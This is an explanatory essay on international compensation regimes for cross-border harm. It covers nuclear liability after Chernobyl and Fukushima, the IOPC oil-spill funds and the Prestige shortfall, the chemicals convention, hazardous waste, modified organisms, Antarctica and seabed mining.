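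### Nobody claimed for Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Governments as far away as Britain restricted the sale of contaminated food, and several compensated their own farmers. The Soviet Union paid foreign victims nothing, although it had paid Canada for Cosmos 954 five years earlier.

The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability. Joining the Vienna Convention would have done little for the victims in Western Europe, since most of their countries belonged to the Paris Convention and the Joint Protocol linking the two did not yet exist. It might also have let Moscow limit the operator's liability to around $50 million.

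That left claims between governments under general international law. The Soviet state ran the reactor itself, so claimants did not need to prove that it had failed to supervise a private company. The plant's staff had broken safety rules and the reactor had serious design flaws, so a claim based on lack of due diligence was plausible. But the Soviet Union had not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and no other court could hear the case without its consent. It was also unclear whether a state owed compensation for such an accident without proof of a breach.

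Much of the foreign loss came from food restrictions that governments had imposed themselves, using radiation limits that varied by country. Soviet officials replied that those governments had overreacted. Britain reserved its right to claim but never used it. Several of the governments with the best claims, including Britain, West Germany and Sweden, had reactors of their own, and a successful claim would have set a precedent against them. This probably explains their restraint as well as any legal difficulty does.

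Governments responded with new treaties instead. Within five months they had agreed on conventions on early warning and emergency assistance, but neither included rules on compensation. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus have all since joined the Vienna Convention.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan belonged to no nuclear liability treaty, but since 1961 its own law had made operators liable even when they were not at fault, with no cap on the amount. The law excused them after a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", but the government refused to apply the exception.

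The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had ¥120 billion of financial security for the site. Private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state paid this sum under a separate agreement. The payment covered about 1% of what TEPCO has since paid.

Without help, TEPCO would soon have been insolvent, so within months parliament created a state-backed facility to keep it going. The government gives the facility bonds, the facility cashes them and passes the money to TEPCO, and TEPCO pays the claimants. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies are repaying most of the money through yearly contributions, funded largely by electricity bills, while taxpayers pay the interest. In 2012 the facility also bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO's shares and took control of the company.

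By 2025, TEPCO had paid roughly ¥11 trillion (about $71 billion, or €61 billion, at late-2025 exchange rates), including money for decontamination. A government committee published guidelines on what each kind of loss was worth, and most claimants settled without going to court. In 2023 the government estimated the whole cost of the disaster, including dismantling the plant, at ¥23.4 trillion.

TEPCO never had anything like ¥11 trillion to spare, but because its liability was unlimited, victims had a legal right to full compensation. The government therefore had to choose between financing their claims and letting the company fail in the middle of the disaster. Under a cap, victims with losses it left uncovered would have had to ask parliament for help. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state did not owe victims damages for failing to make TEPCO prepare for the tsunami.

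The accident also tested channelling. American sailors who had joined the relief effort filed suit in California against TEPCO and General Electric, which had designed the first of the reactors. In 2020 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims. For the claim against General Electric, it applied the Japanese rule that only the operator is liable.

### The losses against the money

No treaty money was available for either disaster, so the table compares the losses with the money that schemes now provide. For Chernobyl it uses Belarus's own estimate of $235 billion in losses over 30 years, which is only a rough guide and leaves out losses in every other country.

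| Money available now | Belarus's losses from Chernobyl ($235 billion) | Compensation after Fukushima ($71 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| CSC, with the fund at 206 million SDR: $0.69 billion | 340 times the money | 103 times |
| Paris and Brussels: €1.5 billion, or $1.74 billion | 135 times | 41 times |
| US domestic pool: $16.3 billion | 14 times | 4 times |

The compensation available under the treaties would cover the losses from an accident like Three Mile Island several times over, but the full European sum would cover only about 2.5% of the losses from one like Fukushima. The American pool, which no treaty requires, is nearly ten times larger than the European one.

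### Do caps subsidise the industry?

Critics argue that a company that does not have to pay for the worst accidents gets free insurance from the people who live near it. *Inadequate Accident Insurance*, by the American anti-nuclear group the Clamshell Alliance, calls the Price-Anderson limit "clearly a subsidy".

The critics are right in principle, but the size of the subsidy depends on how likely a disaster is. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two disasters on this scale, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. An accident as costly as Fukushima would cost about $55 billion more than the American pool covers. At that rate, the uncovered loss averages $5.5 million per reactor each year. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this comes to 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the price of electricity.

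However, two accidents are very little evidence. Newer reactors may be much safer than the record suggests, while an accident upwind of a large city could cost far more than Fukushima. An insurer would also charge much more than the average loss to take on a risk that could bankrupt it. The figure suggests that nuclear power could afford a fee for the uncovered risk, but not that it could afford full insurance.

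A liability cap's effect on safety depends on how rich the operator is. The cap makes little difference to a firm that could not pay more than the cap anyway. But a European utility worth €50 billion would lose at most €700 million in compensation, or 1.4% of its value. For such a company, the cap weakens deterrence well beyond the ordinary judgment-proof problem, which is that a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

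Defenders of caps reply that without them nobody would insure reactors and few countries would ratify the treaties. Insurers do need to know the most they could lose, but that requires a limit on the policy, not on what the operator owes. The Paris Convention allows a country to limit the insurance while leaving the operator's liability unlimited. WNTI lists Germany, Japan and Switzerland among the countries with unlimited liability. Such a law did not stop Japan from building more than 50 reactors by 2011, though investors may have assumed that the state would step in after a disaster, as it did.

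The argument about ratification is stronger. Governments took nearly 18 years to bring the 2004 increases into force, partly because insurers were reluctant to cover environmental damage and injury claims made up to 30 years later. Poor countries have stayed out of the CSC to avoid much smaller sums. Higher minimums would probably have meant fewer members. This is a good reason for low treaty minimums, but it doesn't justify a national cap, since every member can make its operators pay more.

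### Suppliers and negligent parties

From the start, Germany and Austria had doubts about shielding everyone but the operator from liability. When they signed the Paris Convention, they and Greece reserved the right to let victims sue other parties too, provided that the operator's insurance or the state covered those parties' liability. American law is similar in that victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays. This keeps the insurance simple without implying that a negligent manufacturer did nothing wrong. Germany and Austria also reserved the right to hold operators liable for accidents caused by war or exceptional natural disasters.

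Germany later ratified the convention, but Austria, which rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, never did. Austria's 1999 law makes operators liable without limit, allows claims against suppliers, and lets Austrians sue at home over foreign accidents. But a neighbouring country that has not agreed to enforce Austrian judgments may ignore them.

Channelling does victims little harm while the operator's money lasts, because they get paid sooner and by a party whose liability is certain. Once that money runs out, victims cannot claim against a supplier that was badly at fault, even though it may still have billions. A better rule might protect suppliers up to the amount of the compulsory cover and let victims sue negligent ones for losses above it. Suppliers would resist this strongly, as they did in India.

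India's parliament passed a liability law in 2010, when memories of the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster were still strong. The law capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees and let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused an accident. American manufacturers stayed out of the Indian market, but Russia's state-owned supplier kept building reactors at Kudankulam, which suggests that government backing made the risk easier to bear.

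In December 2025, India replaced this law with the SHANTI Act. The operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or, according to Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act*, in cases of intentional misconduct. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) reports that the cap for the largest plants doubled to 30 billion rupees, about $330 million, and that the government covers damage above that, up to a total of 300 million SDR. Smaller plants have lower caps, down to 1 billion rupees for the smallest, so the public would pay most of the cost of a serious accident at one of them.

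*Back in Play*, from the American policy institute CSIS, argues that the change lets US companies compete for Indian reactor contracts, but doubts that India will get the nuclear boom it wants. The detailed rules are still unsettled, and the government was consulting on them in August 2026. A draft described in Indian Infrastructure's *DAE issues Draft SHANTI Rules, 2026* (2026) would impose strict liability and require financial security.

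### Who belongs

| Treaty | Members | Large nuclear states outside |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 16 | United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Ukraine |
| Vienna | 48 in January 2026 | United States, China, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, United Kingdom |
| Joint Protocol | 34 at the last count here | United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, United Kingdom |
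| CSC | 12 | China, France, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine |

The counts for Paris and the Joint Protocol come from OECD NEA (2020) and a companion page from the same agency. The Vienna count comes from Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026), which reports that Burkina Faso's legislature voted that month to join Vienna as part of a nuclear programme with Russia.

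The CSC has changed the most. Britain joined on 1 January 2026 while remaining in the Paris and Brussels conventions. Twelve days later, the members adopted an amendment under which countries without reactors would no longer pay into the international fund. Ghana Embassy's *Ghana signs amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* explains that fear of these payments had kept most African states out. The only African members were Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

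The amendment makes sense if the aim is to bring in potential victims, and those countries would have paid little anyway. But it takes effect only when every member has ratified it (FCDO, *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, 2026), so any one of them can delay it. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed that Lithuania and Poland join the CSC as well, according to BILL's legislative tracker, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026).

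China and South Korea have not joined any of the four treaties, although both have national laws based on similar principles. A 2007 Chinese government directive limited the operator's liability to 300 million yuan, about $42 million, with up to 800 million yuan more from the state. If a reactor on China's east coast contaminated South Korea and Japan, no treaty would determine which country's courts should hear the claims or require governments other than China's to contribute.

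## Oil spills and a fund paid for by oil importers

Nobody has ever drawn on the public money in the European nuclear treaties, but the equivalent for oil tankers pays out every year. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, two intergovernmental bodies with a joint staff in London, have dealt with more than 150 spills and paid £823 million since 1978, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). No other liability treaty has been used for so many claims. The money comes from companies that import oil, most of which had no connection with the ship that caused the spill.

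Governments began work on the scheme after the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and its oil reached British and French beaches. They adopted a convention on shipowners' liability in 1969 and another creating a fund in 1971, then amended both in 1992 to increase the compensation available. The IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) contains the current texts.

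### Three layers of money

The owner of a tanker is strictly liable for pollution damage. The few exceptions include war, an exceptional natural event and sabotage by an outsider. As in the nuclear treaties, victims claim against a single party, so they normally cannot sue the crew, the charterer or the salvors.

The owner's liability is capped at 4.51 million special drawing rights (SDR) for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 SDR for each additional ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. For a 60,000-ton tanker, the cap is about 39 million SDR, or $53 million. The cap does not apply if the owner caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

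| Compensation tier | Who pays | Total available for one spill |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 Civil Liability Convention | The shipowner, through its insurer | 4.51 to 89.77 million SDR ($6 million to $122 million) |
| 1992 Fund | Oil importers in 123 member states | 203 million SDR ($276 million), including the first tier |
| Supplementary Fund (2003) | Oil importers in 34 of those states | 750 million SDR ($1.02 billion), including the first two tiers |

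The 1992 Fund pays when the damage exceeds the shipowner's liability cap, when the owner is bankrupt or uninsured, or when a natural disaster excuses the owner. This is a binding residual liability, but it falls on an industry instead of a government.

The 1992 Fund keeps a modest reserve and raises any further money it needs after a spill. Member states report every company that received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. After a large spill, the members' assembly decides how much money to raise. The Fund divides that sum by the total tonnes these companies received in the year before the spill to set a rate per tonne that every company pays. A company therefore can't reduce its bill by importing less after the accident. A state that leaves the treaty must still ensure that its companies pay for earlier spills.

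In November 2025, for example, the assembly called for £15 million to cover claims from the *Marine Honour*, a tanker that leaked fuel in Singapore in 2024 after a dredger hit it. Companies in member states received about 1.43 billion tonnes of oil in 2024, so the levy is about a penny a tonne. A refiner importing 10 million tonnes would pay around £105,000. Even a spill that used up the whole 203 million SDR would cost importers less than 3 US cents a barrel.

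### Claims without a lawsuit

After the small tanker *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippines in February 2023, the Fund and the ship's insurer opened a joint claims office nearby. It registered 40,842 claims, mainly from fishers. By the end of 2025, about 36,900 claims had received a payment and the office had rejected about 3,500. The Fund paid 2.4 billion pesos of the total, or roughly $41 million.

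The Fund accepts claims for clean-up, property damage, lost income in fishing and tourism, and environmental restoration. Its experts estimate what each kind of business would have earned without the spill. After another Philippine tanker, the *Terranova*, sank in 2024, staff toured coastal towns to collect claims while fisheries experts studied local catches and prices. Such estimates help people prove their losses when they have no financial records.

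Claimants who reject an offer have three years from the damage to sue. They sue in the country where the damage happened, whereas nuclear victims normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. Other member states must enforce the judgment.

### The Prestige shortfall

In November 2002 the tanker *Prestige* broke in two and sank about 260 kilometres off the Spanish coast. It spilled around 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which damaged fishing and tourism in Spain and France, according to IOPC Funds (2016). Compensation was then limited to 135 million SDR (€171.5 million), of which about €25 million was to come from the owner's insurer.

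It soon became clear that the money would run out, so in May 2003 the 1992 Fund limited payments to 15% of each claimant's assessed loss (IOPC Funds, 2003). France's environment minister went on television to condemn the decision as premature, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited*. But the treaty entitles all claimants to the same proportion of their losses, and if the Fund had paid early claimants in full, it could not have done the same for later ones.

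Estimates of the damage kept growing. By 2005 the Fund's director had put the admissible damage in Spain at €303 million or more, while the Spanish government was claiming €662.5 million, according to IOPC Funds (2005). Spain's Supreme Court did not settle the amount until 2018. After corrections, its award came to €1,439 million, which IOPC Funds (2019) divided into €885 million for losses and €554 million for purely environmental and moral damage. The court held that the Fund did not have to pay for the environmental and moral damage.

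The full €171.5 million would have covered 19% of the Spanish losses, but claimants in France and Portugal also had a right to part of it. The Fund's list for the Spanish court set payments at 15.22% of each proven loss, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023). A mussel farmer with a proven loss of €100,000 would get €15,220.

Spain's courts also lifted the owner's cap and held the insurer liable for up to $1 billion, but these rulings had limited practical value. Many tankers belong to companies that own little else and so have little left to pay victims with if the ship sinks. The insurer argued that under its rules it owed nothing until the owner had compensated the victims. *Prestige oil spill aftermath continues to linger* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2023) reports that France and Spain twice failed to defeat this defence in the English courts. The 1992 convention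 lets victims sue an insurer directly, but only up to the owner's ordinary cap.

Governments had begun discussing a third tier of compensation before the *Prestige* sank. After the *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, the Fund limited payments to 80% for a time because it did not know what the claims would total, according to the IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2003). The money was eventually sufficient, partly because the French government and the oil company Total agreed to let other claimants be paid first. IOPC Funds (2009) reported that 5,939 claims had led to payments of €129.7 million by September 2009. The shortfall after the *Prestige* was much more serious. Governments adopted the Supplementary Fund Protocol in May 2003, the same month as the 15% decision, and its preamble refers to victims who receive only a proportion of their claims.

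At the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*, 750 million SDR would have been about €953 million, enough to cover the €885 million in Spanish losses and leave €68 million for France and Portugal. However, the new fund applies only to spills since March 2005, and by the end of 2025 none had been large enough to need it.

The Supplementary Fund's members are mostly rich countries. A member that imports little oil must pay as if it received a million tonnes a year, but even the largest possible payout would cost it only about $840,000. The Philippines, which has had two recent spills with tens of thousands of claimants each, has not joined.

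### Why the levy works

Oil is easier to trace than most pollutants because it washes up where people can see it and laboratories can compare it with a ship's cargo. Victims do not have to identify the ship if they can prove that the oil came from one. The space treaty has no similar rule for a state whose satellite was hit by an unidentified fragment.

The number of payers is also manageable. IOPC Funds (2023) counted just over 420 companies financing the 1992 Fund. Most tanker owners insure through protection and indemnity clubs, mutual insurers that the owners control, so a few organisations can negotiate for the whole industry. When low liability caps for small tankers left importers paying most of the compensation, owners and their clubs voluntarily agreed to reimburse the Fund for part of it. This raised the owner's share for the *Terranova* from 4.51 million SDR to as much as 20 million.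 According to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025), shipowners and oil importers rebalance the costs if either group bears more than 60%.

Oil spills happen often enough that insurers can use decades of claims to set premiums, whereas nuclear insurers have only a handful of serious accidents to work from. Most spills are also affordable. The Funds' payments since 1978 average about £17 million a year, which is trivial for the oil industry.

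The most useful feature of the 1992 liability convention may be that it enforces insurance through ports. Each member must ensure that any tanker entering or leaving its ports with more than 2,000 tons of oil is insured, even if the ship's own country has not joined. A tanker owner therefore needs insurance to deliver oil to most of the world. No similar rule forces a country to join a nuclear convention before it builds a reactor near a border.

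However, the levy does little for safety, because an importer that hires well-maintained ships pays the same rate per tonne as one that hires the cheapest ships available. Any incentive to prevent spills has to come from shipowners' insurance premiums and from separate safety rules, such as the requirement for double hulls.

### Damage and payers left out

For ecological damage, the treaties cover only the cost of reasonable measures to restore the environment and profits lost because of its decline. If a spill kills a seabird colony that nobody can restore and nobody earned money from, the Fund owes nothing for the birds. The treaties cover damage only within a country's 200-mile zone, so they exclude damage to the high seas, but they do cover measures taken there to protect a coast.

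There is a practical argument for this. If the Spanish court's €554 million for environmental and moral damage had counted against the same €171.5 million, the maximum share covered would have dropped from 19% to 12%. Fishing families would have competed with their own government for a larger part of the fund. But this is an argument for setting aside a separate sum for ecological damage, or for paying those claims last, and the treaties provide for neither.

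The choice of payers can also be criticized. Oil producers contribute nothing unless they also import. Russia reported no qualifying imports for 2024, yet the 1992 Fund has open cases for two tankers, *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, that had accidents there that year. Any compensation would come mainly from importers in countries such as India, Japan and South Korea. The Fund can withhold payment on a government's own claims if the country's reports or contributions are two years overdue, and Russia is one of 16 states in that position.

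Two of the world's largest oil importers, mainland China and the United States, are also outside the Fund. Still, importers are a practical group to charge. Refineries are fixed in place, their governments can make them pay, and some of the cost probably passes back to producers through the price of oil. The Funds received 98% of the contributions due in 2025.

### The shadow fleet

The scheme was designed for tankers with real owners and insurers. Since sanctions on Russian oil tightened in 2022, a growing shadow fleet of old ships with obscure owners and doubtful insurance has carried that oil. The IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) puts this fleet at 600 to 1,100 ships. Some fly the flag of a country that never registered them. In January 2026 two shadow tankers got into trouble in the Mediterranean and needed tugs.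 Together they carried more than twice as much oil as the *Prestige* spilled.

Port checks fail here because a tanker can pass a country's coast without entering its ports. That leaves the insurance checks to the ports where the oil is loaded or delivered, which benefit from the trade. A country that let an uninsured ship sail under its flag might be liable for the damage, but if the ship's flag is false, there is no such country to hold liable.

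Victims in member states could still claim compensation. The treaties make no exception for sanctioned oil, and the 203 million SDR limit is the same whether or not the owner pays. If an uninsured 60,000-ton tanker caused a spill that used up the limit, importers would pay the owner's $53 million share as well as their own.

This has already happened on a small scale. In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago with no insurer and no known flag, and investigators still have not established who owned it. Angola arrested the tug linked to the case, but it escaped. By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid about $6.5 million. An insured owner would have paid up to $6.1 million of that.

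The exclusion for acts of war is a more serious gap. Insurance Day's *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill* reports an official as saying that the Funds would probably pay for a spill from an uninsured shadow fleet tanker unless hostilities caused it. Attackers have increasingly targeted tankers outside the usual war zones. If a drone sank one off a fishing coast, neither the owner nor the 1992 Fund would have to pay, and the victims would have no claim under the treaties.

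### A similar fund for chemicals

In 1996 governments adopted the Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention, which applies a close copy of the oil scheme to other dangerous cargoes. Shipowners would again pay first, followed by a fund financed by the companies that receive the cargo, up to a total of 250 million SDR ($340 million). The convention covers deaths, injuries, fires and explosions as well as pollution.

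Too few states ratified the treaty. Many found it hard to track and report thousands of different substances, and a 2010 protocol simplified the rules. States also had a reason not to ratify early, since importers in the first few member states would have to finance the whole fund. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden solved this by ratifying together in April 2026, so that they would share the costs more evenly.

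That brought the number of members to 12, the minimum for the treaty to take effect. Their companies had received 49.5 million tonnes of the relevant cargo in 2025, above the required 40 million, according to the HNS Convention website. Finland joined in June as the 13th member. IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) confirms that the treaty will take effect on 29 November 2027. That is 31 years after governments adopted the original, compared with seven years for the first oil fund.

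In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker full of jet fuel, off the English coast. MarineLink reported that the Funds could not pay compensation because jet fuel evaporates too quickly to count as oil under the 1992 conventions. The UK government's *NCP Claims and Compensation* (2024) explains that victims of such a spill need a valid claim under ordinary British law, and that a general cap limits shipowners' liability. Britain was not among the 13 states that had joined the HNS Convention by the end of June 2026.

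## Hazardous waste, modified organisms, Antarctica and the seabed

Some liability agreements have fared even worse than the chemicals treaty. A 1999 protocol on hazardous waste and a 2005 annex on accidents in Antarctica are still not in force. A 2010 protocol on genetically modified organisms did enter into force, but only after governments took most of the international liability out of it. In 2011, an international court concluded that nobody might be obliged to pay for some damage from deep seabed mining. It suggested a fund to cover such damage, and governments then spent years discussing it.

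### Hazardous waste

In the 1980s, companies in rich countries were shipping growing amounts of toxic waste to poor countries, many of which could not dispose of it safely. The Basel Convention of 1989 requires an exporter to get the importing country's written consent. Governments later spent six years negotiating a protocol on who pays if the waste does harm, and adopted it in December 1999.

Suppose a factory in Botswana ships 20 tonnes of used solvent to a treatment plant in Ghana. Under the text kept by the University of Oslo, whoever notified the authorities of the shipment, here the factory, is strictly liable until the plant takes possession of the waste. The plant is liable after that. If nobody notified the authorities, the exporter is liable. The shipping company is not strictly liable, but like anyone else, it must pay for harm it causes by being careless or breaking the Convention's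 rules.

National law caps strict liability, but the cap can't be lower than a minimum that rises with the weight of the shipment. For 20 tonnes, the minimum is 2 million SDR, or $2.7 million, according to the bilingual text in *Basel Sözleşmesi*, from Turkey's environment ministry. Liability for fault has no cap. Companies must carry insurance for at least the minimum, but the Protocol creates no fund or other second tier of compensation. Like the International Law Commission's later principles, it does not oblige states to pay what a company cannot.

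The Protocol needs 20 ratifications and has 12, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage*. Thirteen governments, most of them European, signed it, but only Colombia went on to ratify. The other 11 members, including Ghana, Ethiopia and Yemen, joined without having signed. The latest to join was the State of Palestine in 2019.

In *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the annex on liability*, a study mainly about Antarctica, Ferrada and Caldera presume that the Protocol failed because the countries that generate the most hazardous waste did not support it. The list of members fits that explanation. Exporting countries would have had to make their companies buy the insurance, while much of the benefit would have gone to people in other countries. Governments have also often objected that the minimum limits were too high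 and that their insurers did not offer suitable cover.

A ban on part of the same trade was more successful than the liability protocol. In 1995 the Convention's members voted to stop rich countries from exporting hazardous waste to poorer ones, and the ban took effect in 2019, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment organisation. The European Union had already put the ban into its own law in the 1990s, so its members gave up very little by ratifying it, whereas the liability protocol would have imposed new costs on them.

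The Council of Europe had adopted a much broader treaty, the Lugano Convention, in 1993. It covered dangerous substances, modified organisms and waste sites, whether or not the damage crossed a border. It made operators strictly liable without a cap, including for the cost of restoring the environment, and required judges to consider how dangerous an activity was when deciding whether it had caused the harm. Nine governments signed the convention, but none ratified it, although it needed only three ratifications to take effect.

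In 2004 the European Union adopted a directive that requires national authorities to make operators prevent and repair environmental damage, instead of giving injured people a right to sue. Negotiators on modified organisms were moving toward the same approach.

### Modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 governs trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seed. Its negotiators could not agree on liability, so they promised to start work on it later. African countries and Malaysia wanted binding international rules that would let victims sue in national courts. Countries that exported modified crops resisted, and in 2008 the two sides agreed on a compromise based on official orders to repair damage. Governments adopted the result in 2010 as the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol.

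Under this treaty, if a modified organism from abroad causes significant damage to biodiversity, the affected country's authorities must identify the operator, assess the damage and decide what the operator should do about it. They can also order preventive action if damage is sufficiently likely. If the operator does nothing, the authorities may do the work themselves and recover the cost. Ferrada and Caldera note that the measures can include restoring what was lost or replacing it with something equivalent.

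Almost everything else depends on national law. Each country decides how to prove causation, which of the developer, exporter, importer or farmer counts as the operator, and whether to cap the operator's liability. A country can keep its existing civil liability rules for claims by private victims. Countries may demand insurance, but the treaty doesn't require it.

The liability treaty for modified organisms took effect in March 2018 with 41 parties, according to IISD (2018), a Canadian policy institute. By 2026 it had 55, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol*. The big exporters of modified crops have not joined it. The United States, Canada and Argentina never joined the underlying Cartagena Protocol, and Brazil signed the liability treaty in 2012 but has not ratified it. Six large seed and chemical companies offered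 a private arrangement in which they agreed to go to arbitration if a government claimed that one of their products had damaged biodiversity.

### A gene drive that crosses borders

The treaty works best for something like a contaminated seed shipment, where the authorities can find the importer and destroy the crop. A gene drive would be much harder to deal with. It is a genetic modification that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so a parent carrying it passes it to nearly all its offspring instead of half. Researchers have used drives to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes.

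If mating is random and the drive does not harm its carriers, its share of the relevant gene copies grows from *p* to *p* × [1 + *c*(1 − *p*)] in one generation, where *c* is the fraction of the ordinary copies paired with the drive that it converts. With *c* at 90%, a drive that starts in 1% of gene copies reaches 22% after five generations and about 95% after nine. For mosquitoes, nine generations take less than a year. Crossing a continent would take longer because the insects also have to travel, but nobody would need to release any more of them.

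Imagine that country A allows a charity-funded institute to release such mosquitoes. A few years later the drive has reached 15 countries. In one of them, country B, a native fish that feeds on mosquito larvae is dying out.

The Supplementary Protocol covers organisms that cross a border unintentionally, so B's authorities can order the institute to respond. But the institute may have no staff or property in B. If B does the work itself and wins a judgment for the cost, the treaty does not require A's courts to enforce that judgment. B must also show under its own law that the drive, rather than drought or pesticides, is killing the fish. A's government may owe nothing if it assessed the risks properly before approving the release.

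It is also unclear what the institute could do, since nobody can collect the mosquitoes. In principle, scientists could release a second gene drive to overwrite the first, but it would spread through the same 15 countries, and some of them might want to keep the original because it was preventing malaria. The treaty gives each government duties within its own borders but provides no way to decide between governments that disagree.

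A government's strongest power is therefore to refuse permission beforehand. Burkina Faso, which belongs to the treaty, ordered the research project Target Malaria to stop work there in August 2025, although the project had not released a gene drive. But B cannot refuse permission for a release in A.

### Antarctica and the clean-up nobody did

Antarctica has no government to order a clean-up, so the rules have to bind operators through their home countries. Annex VI to the Antarctic environmental protocol covers accidents that significantly harm the Antarctic environment or are about to. Whoever organised the expedition or cruise must respond promptly. If they don't, another country may respond and recover its reasonable costs from the organiser without proving fault.

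If nobody responds, the operator must pay the cost of a proper response into a fund run by the Antarctic Treaty's secretariat. When the UK government put the Annex into British law, it said the money would go towards protecting the Antarctic environment in future. The rule is clever because without it, an operator whose ship sank somewhere too remote to reach would owe nothing.

But the liability caps weaken it. *南極の事故費用、活動の主宰者に負担義務* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the cap for a 30,000-ton ship as 12.2 million SDR, or $16.6 million. The cap is 3 million SDR for activities that don't involve ships, such as flights and research stations. If a 30,000-ton cruise ship leaks oil and a proper response would cost $40 million, the company can do nothing and owe at most $16.6 million. Failing to respond doesn't lift the cap, which disappears only if the company caused the accident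 intentionally or recklessly. National law has to make up the difference with orders and penalties.

Ferrada and Caldera mainly criticize the Annex for never requiring compensation for the damage itself. An operator that responds properly owes nothing more, however bad the damage. In 1989 the Argentine ship *Bahía Paraíso* sank off the Antarctic Peninsula and severely damaged the environment. They think the Annex would probably have imposed no liability, because there was an emergency response.

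An abandoned 1988 convention on Antarctic mining would have gone further and made operators strictly liable for environmental damage. Governments banned mining instead, which removed one reason for strict rules. Ferrada and Caldera suggest that the Annex is also weaker because governments were writing rules for themselves. Private mining companies would have paid under the 1988 convention, whereas most operators under the Annex, apart from tour companies, are national research programmes. If a state operator owes money to the fund, the treaty's members first try to agree on the sum at a meeting where the debtor must also consent. If that fails, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice or arbitration.

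The Annex takes effect only when all 28 states entitled to take part in the 2005 decision have approved it, and 19 have. Japan's cabinet decided to accept it on 24 November 2026, which will leave the United States, China, South Korea, India, Brazil, Argentina, Belgium and Bulgaria still to approve it. Colombia and Czechia have also approved it, as has Türkiye according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Annex VI to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, but these three don't count towards the 28.

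The American approval matters most. US companies ran 312 of the 583 tourist voyages in the 2024–25 season, when more than 80,000 tourists landed.

### The gap in the seabed rules

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters belong to mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority licenses companies to explore for them, and each company needs a state to sponsor it. In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific island country that wanted to sponsor a company, told the Authority that it could not afford the lawsuits if something went wrong and wanted to know how much risk it was taking.

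The Authority put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. In an advisory opinion of February 2011, the judges unanimously held that a sponsoring state has a duty of due diligence. It must pass suitable laws, supervise the company, take precautions and make sure the company assesses environmental effects. A state that has done all this owes nothing for damage the company causes, even if the company cannot pay. The judges applied the same basic duties to rich and poor countries because they did not want companies to seek out "sponsoring States of convenience".

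The judges acknowledged that under these rules, nobody would pay if the state had been careful and the company was bankrupt. They held that the Convention did not allow for residual liability, and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

Making the sponsoring state strictly liable would not have filled the gap by itself, because small states can be judgment-proof, as companies can. Nauru's economy produces roughly $150 million a year, so it could not pay for a billion-dollar accident.

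The Authority has since added an Environmental Compensation Fund to its draft mining regulations. The fund would pay to prevent, limit or repair damage when the Authority cannot recover the cost from the company or its sponsor. Its money would come from sources such as a share of the Authority's fees and penalties, but the 2019 draft did not specify those shares.

A fund like this would be nearly empty when the first mines opened, which is also when companies would know least about the risks. If it collected $10 million a year and an accident in the third year did $500 million in damage, it could pay 6% of the cost. The first companies would need to contribute a large sum in advance or carry enough insurance to cover the early years.

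The Authority's council ended its July 2025 session without adopting the regulations, so the fund still did not exist 14 years after the opinion. A few months earlier, The Metals Company, which owns the company that Nauru sponsors, had applied for permission to mine under American law instead. The United States is not a party to the Convention, so a mine that operated only under an American permit would have no sponsoring state under the Convention and no obligation to pay into the fund.

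### Who can claim for places no state owns

Even when money is available, someone has to be entitled to claim it. *Liability for Environmental Harm to the Global Commons*, by Craik, Davenport and Mackenzie, examines this problem in Antarctica, the deep seabed and the high seas. Compensation normally goes to a person or state that has lost something. The owner of a broken undersea cable could claim on that basis, but most life on the seabed has no owner. If a fish stock on the high seas collapses, the loss might belong to the countries with fishing quotas or to the whole world, and compensating both in full could mean paying for the same fish twice.

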